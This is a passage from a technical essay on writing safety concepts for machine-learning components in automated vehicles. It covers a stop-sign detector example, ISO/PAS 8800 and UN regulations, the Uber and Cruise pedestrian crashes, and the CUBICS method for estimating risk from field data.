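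- for the requirements, the definition of the input space, the AI safety requirements, and the known insufficiencies with the parts of the input space they affect
- for the design, the architecture, the development process and the implemented component
- for the data, a description of the dataset's life cycle, evidence from each of its phases, the safety analyses of the dataset and the dataset requirements
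- for testing, a verification report, the integrated system and a validation report

Verification checks the AI system against its own safety requirements. Validation checks whether the system, once it is part of the vehicle, meets the requirements assigned to it. The stop-sign detector could pass verification and fail validation, for instance by reaching an average precision of 0.90 but missing one sign in 20.

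The robustness requirement, for example, covers all four grades of fog. In the tests, the chosen network kept an average precision of 0.90 only up to a haze level of 0.5, on the scale used by the program that added artificial haze to the images. If "high" fog is thicker than that, the network meets its requirement in only part of the input space, and its developers have to report this upwards.

The developers must translate a limit such as "works up to haze 0.5" into something the vehicle can observe, such as visibility in metres, because a car's sensors can't measure a setting in an image-editing program. They should also report how often the network misses signs beyond that limit. The vehicle's engineers can then choose a remedy, such as excluding thick fog from the operating domain, as Hawkins suggests, or slowing the car down. If the detector finds signs reliably only within 40 metres,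 the top speed falls from about 64 to 42 km/h under the same assumptions. The engineers then pass the new limit back to the developers as a changed requirement, and the developers test the network again at 40 metres.

The sixth entry should also list insufficiencies that the data can cause. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads for a car that will drive in Britain. The developers removed signs that do not exist in Britain, but this did not move the remaining signs to the left side of the road, where British drivers expect most of them. The images also contained too little heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic rain with a generative AI model and checked random samples. The document should state that the evidence for heavy rain comes partly from artificial images.

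Another data requirement is that the dataset include samples of every viable combination of the six features. Their grades give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The dataset has 43 classes of sign and an average of about 1,200 images per class, so it cannot include even one image of each class in each combination. Some combinations are impossible, and engineers might reasonably decide that others don't matter. The document should record which ones they left out, because investigators should check those first after an accident.

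### Guards, independence and assumptions

The example has one guard, the check that rejects unusable images. Hawkins writes only that a rejection could trigger a safe-state mechanism in the encompassing system, so the seventh entry is nearly empty. A complete entry would specify how many consecutive rejected frames trigger the fallback, what the car then does, and how long that takes. At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier calculation has 2.9 seconds to recognize a sign. If the fallback starts only after three seconds of bad images, it may already be too late to brake gently. The entry must also define the safe state, which on a fast road should probably be a lower speed and a planned stop.

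It is also unclear whether rejected frames count towards the 95% in the first requirement. Excluding them would let developers improve the score by rejecting every difficult image. Counting them means that a dirty camera makes the network fail its requirement, but this is safer because the car does not see the sign in a rejected frame.

A map is the natural choice for an independent second source. Hawkins mentions that the system could use the vehicle's satellite position to estimate how likely a stop sign is. A map works in fog and low sun, so it complements a camera well. But it does not contain temporary signs that road workers have just put up, and if its makers used a similar network to find signs, it may also lack the ones the camera misses. The eighth entry should list each shared cause of failure. It should also rule out using ASIL decomposition to lower the camera's integrity level,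 since the map cannot achieve the safety goal by itself.

The assumptions in the ninth entry are easy to overlook because each seems obvious to the person who makes it. The example contains at least these:

| Assumption | Who has to confirm it |
|---|---|
| The braking is as good as the 80-metre figure implies, even on a wet road | Brake engineers |
| The database does not discard a stop sign on the vehicle's path | Database developers |
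| Other work deals with hardware failures and with systematic faults in the computer | Hardware and software engineers |
| The vehicle's camera is comparable to the one that took the training images | Camera supplier |

Each assumption is a requirement that someone else must meet. If nobody has accepted that requirement, the safety concept has a gap that testing the network cannot reveal.

### Acceptance and revision

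An acceptance criterion must be one that a system can fail. The average precision of 0.90 meets this condition. The criterion in the discussion of fog is weaker, requiring the network to be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs. The example doesn't say how many signs such a driver misses in fog, and the robustness requirement that the comparison is supposed to support doesn't mention human drivers.

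The choice between candidate networks also needs a criterion. The developers train many networks, keep those that meet both machine-learning requirements, and select one that is Pareto optimal, which means that no other candidate has both fewer missed signs and fewer false ones. Several candidates usually qualify. One may miss fewer signs and another may stop less often for billboards, so somebody has to decide how much worse a missed sign is than a false stop. Hawkins asks the developers to consider the effect of each error on the vehicle and to record their reasons. The weighting of the two errors affects the risk to the public, so the vehicle's safety engineers should set it before the developers compare the networks.

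The score of the best of many candidates also overstates its performance, since part of its lead will be luck. The example deals with this well by having people outside the development work assemble a separate set of test images, with extra images at the extremes of each feature and in difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

The assumptions already provide most of the triggers for the eleventh entry. A new camera, a higher top speed, another country, a redesigned database or a new network, even one with a higher score, should each prompt a review of the table rows that depend on it. A trigger works best when it specifies the entry it affects and the person who has to act.

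### What the rules demand on paper

ISO 26262 requires a safety case as well as functional and technical safety concepts, which are separate work products. The standard leaves much of the safety case's form open, and MISRA, a British group best known for its rules on programming vehicle software, published guidelines on safety arguments in 2019. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) builds on these and treats personal transport as a service. The ISO 26262 safety concepts deal with faults, so they leave little room for the sixth entry, known insufficiencies.

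ISO/PAS 8800 fills that gap. It focuses on how to build an assurance argument for each project and does not set error rates. ISO explains that AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. Two teams could therefore follow the document properly and set very different limits for missed signs.

The specification is already due for replacement. ISO marked it "to be revised" in February 2026. In March it dropped a plan to add a second part, according to the entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026). The work now continues as a series of full international standards. The series includes a part on definitions and one on general requirements, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), which ISO registered in October. The general requirements will apply to any AI technology and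 leave machine learning to later parts. Two technical reports have also been under way since June, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). The second might eventually help with questions such as how to get from frames to signs.

**UN Regulation 157.** Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but cars must meet UN vehicle regulations to be sold in countries that apply them. Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations treaty record, 2020). Its fourth annex sets special requirements for functional and operational safety (UN Economic Commission for Europe).

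The annex defines the safety concept as the measures that keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk with or without a fault, which is broad enough to cover cases such as a network missing a sign in fog. The manufacturer has to describe the system's inputs, outputs, layout and software architecture, explain its fallbacks, and analyse how it would behave under each hazard or fault. Driver assistance has separate rules in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024.

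The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles are similar. Under the heading "Safety Concept", a draft by the European Commission (2021) asks the manufacturer to state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, outline the software architecture and describe the main design provisions. A manufacturer could do all of this without giving any error rates. The adopted regulation (available on EUR-Lex) also requires documents that demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and over the system's lifetime.

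The newest UN rules for automated driving, which cover vehicles that drive themselves without supervision at least part of the time, put more weight on the safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but that the rules prescribe no fixed tests. Japan's representative described the rules similarly at a UN session in March, as relying more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring in service than on pass marks (minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN News (2026) adds that the management system must be audited and cover the whole life of the driving system, and that test environments must meet strict credibility criteria.

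There are two legal texts, which differ in status. UNECE adopted the framework for autonomous vehicles, including Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on 24 June 2026 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The regulation does not bind anyone directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, each signatory starts its own process to bring parts or all of it into national law and can decline with a written explanation.

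The other text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a June proposal that would require the manufacturer to describe how each driving feature responds to failures, whether by fallback, redundancy, diverse systems or switching off the automated driving. The manufacturer would also have to document the coverage and limits of each simulation tool. These duties correspond to the seventh and eighth entries of the contents list and to the quality of the evidence in the fifth.

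Authorities still have little help in judging what manufacturers submit. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a draft of the guidance on what evidence to provide, with further changes planned for a September session. A UN reference document on AI in vehicles is due in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency investigates defects afterwards. The consumer organization Consumer Reports (2026) welcomed the demand for a separate safety case for each driving feature, but warned that it could become "a documentation exercise" if nobody independent evaluates it. It also asked how anyone would measure equivalence to a careful human driver. A detailed safety concept would help with both problems, because an outside reviewer can check a limit of one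 missed sign in 5,000 but can hardly check a claim that a car is as safe as a careful driver.

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer's technical file must contain the risk assessment, the protective measures and, where appropriate, the residual risks. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it must also describe the system's capabilities and limitations and, where appropriate, the data and testing behind the system. This comes close to requiring the sixth entry by law. If a safety component uses machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, the manufacturer cannot assess it alone and must involve an outside body.

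**Nuclear plants.** British nuclear regulation requires operators to produce a safety case but does not list what it must contain. In its guidance on computer-based safety systems, the regulator asks for evidence that the developers worked to a high standard and, separately, for an independent examination of the finished product. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States jointly published principles for AI, which create no new requirements.

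Requiring both lines of support would expose a weakness in many documents about learned components. Records of careful data collection and training provide only the first. For the stop-sign detector, the second would require people outside the project to count missed signs on roads the developers had never used.

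## Checking the safety concept against accidents, field data and retraining

Engineers write most of a safety concept before the system has driven very far, so some of the concept's assumptions will be wrong. Accident investigations can reveal which ones. Two crashes of automated cars have unusually detailed public records. The investigators looked for causes and did not assess a safety concept, so the links made here between their findings and entries in a safety concept are an interpretation.

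### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American federal agency, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

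The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The label alternated between "vehicle" and "other", then changed to "bicycle", back to "other" and to "bicycle" again. Each change erased her tracking history, so the system predicted either that she was standing still or that she was moving with the traffic in the next lane. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assume that pedestrians could cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from their movement while the label stayed the same.

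The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system to sound an alert and slow down gently when that happened, rather than brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

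Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself. Uber also limited the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when it recognized the emergency. If it had started braking at once under this limit, it would still have reached her at about 56 km/h. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced that speed to about 37 km/h.

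The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

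The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had used two people per car until five months before the crash, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

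The right-hand column of the table is the interpretation.

| What the NTSB found | What was missing or wrong in the safety concept |
|---|---|
| The software did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk | The requirements left out a common situation |
| Each new label erased the object's history | The interface between perception and path prediction had no requirement for unstable labels |
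| The system delayed braking for one second without an alert | The reaction time did not fit the time left before a collision |
| Uber switched off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it | No other part took over the requirement allocated to this guard |
| One operator was the main protection in an emergency | Nobody had confirmed that an operator would stay attentive |

Uber had the information to correct the first of these entries. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Operator training also covered these encounters, which the software did not account for.

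After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking active, removed the delay, kept each object's history when its label changed and returned to two operators. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, so that result would not justify removing the delay at 70 km/h.

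### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why, and filed a redacted version of the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for judging collisions detected only the woman's raised leg. The system placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over after this kind of side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map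 mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system did not treat the position as a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. It also concluded that the system's unstable classification of the woman did not affect the decision to pull over, because after a collision the system treats every object other than a vehicle as a person. The error that mattered was in the system's estimate of her position. The car stopped only because its monitoring software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction. The system never recognized that someone was under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

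In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2024) independently examines the public reports. He treats the case as an example of functional insufficiency and criticizes the term "minimal risk condition" because a stopped car is not necessarily in the least risky state. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until the positions of all vulnerable people nearby are known, including anyone who may be underneath it. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car moved without waiting for them.

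The safety concept's hazard list needed an entry for moving with a person under the car, and the fallback needed a condition that prevents it from starting in that state. The independence argument was also weak, because the car chose its fallback using object tracking that had just lost the woman. The concept also assumed that the map was correct, and that assumption needed a check.

A rule against ever moving after a collision would create other dangers, for instance on a fast road. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pullovers because people had criticized its stranded cars for blocking traffic. Waiting briefly for remote staff would have been a reasonable compromise on this street.

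Koopman and Exponent differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman in the first place. Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was when she landed in its lane. If the car reacted only then, it had no time to detect her. But the Nissan had hit her about two seconds earlier. Exponent nevertheless doubts in its summary that reacting to that collision would have prevented the second one, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. Koopman argues more convincingly that the car should have treated the first collision as a warning.

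### Estimating how often it could happen again

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. After three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, it estimated that a collision involving this flaw and a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). The fleet had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. If the true rate were one in 100 million miles, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance would be 5%. At one in 10 million, it would be 39%. A single crash is weak evidence, but it fits the higher rate better.

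The American road safety agency, NHTSA, had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation in January 2025, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these were collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car tried to avoid the collision and failed.

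NHTSA closed the case because the recall addressed the behaviour after a collision and because Cruise had ceased operations. It did not decide whether the cars had shown "appropriate caution". The ratio of one collision to about 220 conflicts does not settle this either, since it depends on what Cruise counted as a conflict. "Appropriate caution" becomes testable only when designers add the missing acceptance criterion to the safety concept, for example by specifying how far a car must slow down for a person in a crosswalk. The Cruise car in San Francisco had more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived.

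### Counting errors without harm

Developers can run a component in shadow mode to learn about its errors before anyone gets hurt. The component receives real sensor data and produces outputs, but the vehicle ignores them. Developers can also let the component control the vehicle behind a guard that blocks dangerous outputs. Both methods can test an allocation quickly. If 100 cars each pass 50 stop signs a day, they collect 15,000 encounters in three days, enough in principle to check a budget of 2×10⁻⁴ misses per sign. Repeated passes of the same sign provide much less evidence than passes of different signs.

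To recognize that a component has missed an object, developers need a second source of information, such as a map, another sensor or a person who labels the recordings. If both the component and this source miss a pedestrian, nobody records an error. The error count is therefore too low for shared failures, which are the ones that redundancy does not protect against.

Shadow mode also has the weakness of an offline test. Running a component behind a guard is a closed-loop test, but the guard changes the conditions. For example, driving a network only behind a speed limiter produces no evidence about how it behaves above the limit.

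### CUBICS

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, published in August, describe a method that sorts field data by conditions such as weather and light. It has four steps:

1. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations. With rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night, there are eight.
2. For each situation, they define a guarantee, such as "the detector does not miss a pedestrian", and estimate how likely the component is to fulfil it.
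3. They update the estimates with every new observation.
4. They weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs and add them up. The result is the component's overall risk.

The method uses subjective logic, a form of probability theory that records how much evidence supports an estimate. With r successes and f failures in a situation, the estimated probability of success E and the uncertainty u are:

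E = (r + aW) / (r + f + W)

u = W / (r + f + W)

The constant a, here 0.5, is the success probability that engineers assume before they have any data, and W, here 2, is the weight they give to this assumption. With no data, the success probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. Five successes and 17 failures give a success probability of 6/24 = 0.25 and an uncertainty of 2/24 ≈ 0.083.

This cautious starting value can dominate the result. If engineers have no data on a situation that accounts for one encounter in 1,000, its assumed failure probability of 0.5 adds 5×10⁻⁴ to the overall risk, more than twice the whole budget for the stop sign.

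When it is uncertain which situation the car is in, CUBICS splits the observation between the possible situations. If the chances are 80% for a dry road and 20% for a wet one, a failure counts as 0.8 failures on dry roads and 0.2 on wet ones. This ignores that the failure is evidence about the situation. If the component fails in 1% of cases on dry roads and 20% on wet ones, there is an 83% chance that the failure happened on a wet road. Splitting observations this way therefore makes difficult situations look easier than they are.

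### A change in exposure

The following invented example has two situations, and a budget of 0.005 misses per encounter.

| | Clear day | Rainy night | Overall miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses in shadow mode | 8 in 8,998 encounters | 19 in 998 encounters | |
| Estimated miss probability | 0.001 | 0.02 | |
| Exposure in summer | 90% | 10% | 0.0029 |
| Exposure in winter | 70% | 30% | 0.0067 |

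In summer, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, which is within the budget. In winter, it more than doubles and exceeds the budget, although nobody has changed the network. The same could happen if a taxi service extended its hours into the night.

CUBICS shows this only if engineers enter the new exposure themselves. If it learns exposure by adding new encounters to the old ones, its risk estimate changes very slowly. After 1,000 winter encounters, rainy nights would still make up only about 12% of all encounters, and the estimated risk would be about 0.0032, roughly the same as a single pooled error rate. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that CUBICS never discounts old evidence and assumes a fixed failure rate in each situation.

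### How well CUBICS worked

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates but remained more uncertain for rare situations. The true situation was always known in the simulation, so it did not test the division of observations among situations.

They then applied the method to YOLOv12, an object detector, using the 10,000 labelled validation images of a public driving dataset rather than data from cars in shadow mode.

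| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The weighted total from CUBICS was also 65.3%, as expected when the exposure comes from the same images. Its uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate. The practical benefit of CUBICS is its breakdown, where one can see a weakness in fog that isn't visible in the total.

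Recall in fog at dawn or dusk appears to be inadequate, although Herd and colleagues give these conditions as an example of a situation where recall looks adequate but needs more testing. If the 22 people are treated as independent cases, the 95% range for recall is about 10% to 44%, well below the clear-day figure. Several of them may appear in the same image, which would make the range wider.

Wrong weather labels are a bigger problem than the paper suggests. It concludes that they mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false confidence. But by its own formulas, moving 1% of the clear-day results into the fog category would double the estimated recall in fog to about 51% and reduce the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. A few dozen wrong labels can therefore make performance in a rare situation look better, and more thoroughly tested, than it is.

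The counts also give every missed person the same weight, whether near or far. Herd and colleagues note that failures may cluster within a situation, as with the dark coats. Adding clothing and distance as conditions would help, but each added condition multiplies the number of situations and leaves less data for each situation.

### What retraining invalidates

Field counts measure the performance of the network that produced them. Suppose an old network missed 10 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, and its retrained replacement misses 1%. After 1,000 more encounters, the combined record would show about 20 misses in 11,000, or 0.18%, less than a fifth of the new network's true rate. Engineers therefore have to start new counts after retraining or justify how much weight they give the old ones.

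The recordings remain useful because developers can run the new network on the same drives, compare it with the old one and review the cases where the two disagree. This saves a lot of labelling, but it doesn't reveal errors that both networks make. Developers also like to train on the images that the old network got wrong, and those images are then no longer a fair test.

A guard's guarantee can still hold after retraining if the guarantee does not depend on the model, as Wan and colleagues proved. Engineers still have to recheck the guard's timing and how often it intervenes needlessly. A guard that reads the network's internal activations or confidence scores needs new thresholds, because the same values may mean something different in the retrained network. Claims that two detectors rarely miss the same person also need new evidence.

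The table lists changes that should reopen the safety concept.

| Change | What engineers have to renew | What they can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network with the same interface | Error rates, shared misses with other detectors, rate of needless interventions | Hazard list, guard's proof, labelled recordings |
| New season, operating hours or area | Exposure, and data on situations that used to be rare | Error rates for situations that have not changed |
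| New tracker or planner | Hazard boundary, closed-loop tests | The network's error rates per image |
| Change to a guard, fallback or emergency brake | Proof, reaction times, hazards that the fallback can cause | The network's error rates |
| Fewer human supervisors | Evidence that the remaining people can react in time | Technical tests that did not rely on supervisors |

The last two rows are easy to overlook because the network stays the same. Uber switched off a safeguard and removed the second operator. Each decision seemed reasonable on technical or practical grounds, but together they left one distracted person as the main protection in an emergency.

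An accident or near miss should also lead to a review of the safety concept, but that can happen only if the people who maintain the concept learn of the event. Cruise's remote staff apparently knew almost at once that the car had dragged a pedestrian, yet according to Koopman's reconstruction, the crisis team had to work this out from the data about six hours later. Cruise kept its driverless fleet running in other cities until 26 October, two days after California had suspended its permits. The entry on revision should therefore state who must report such an event, how quickly, and who may stop the fleet.
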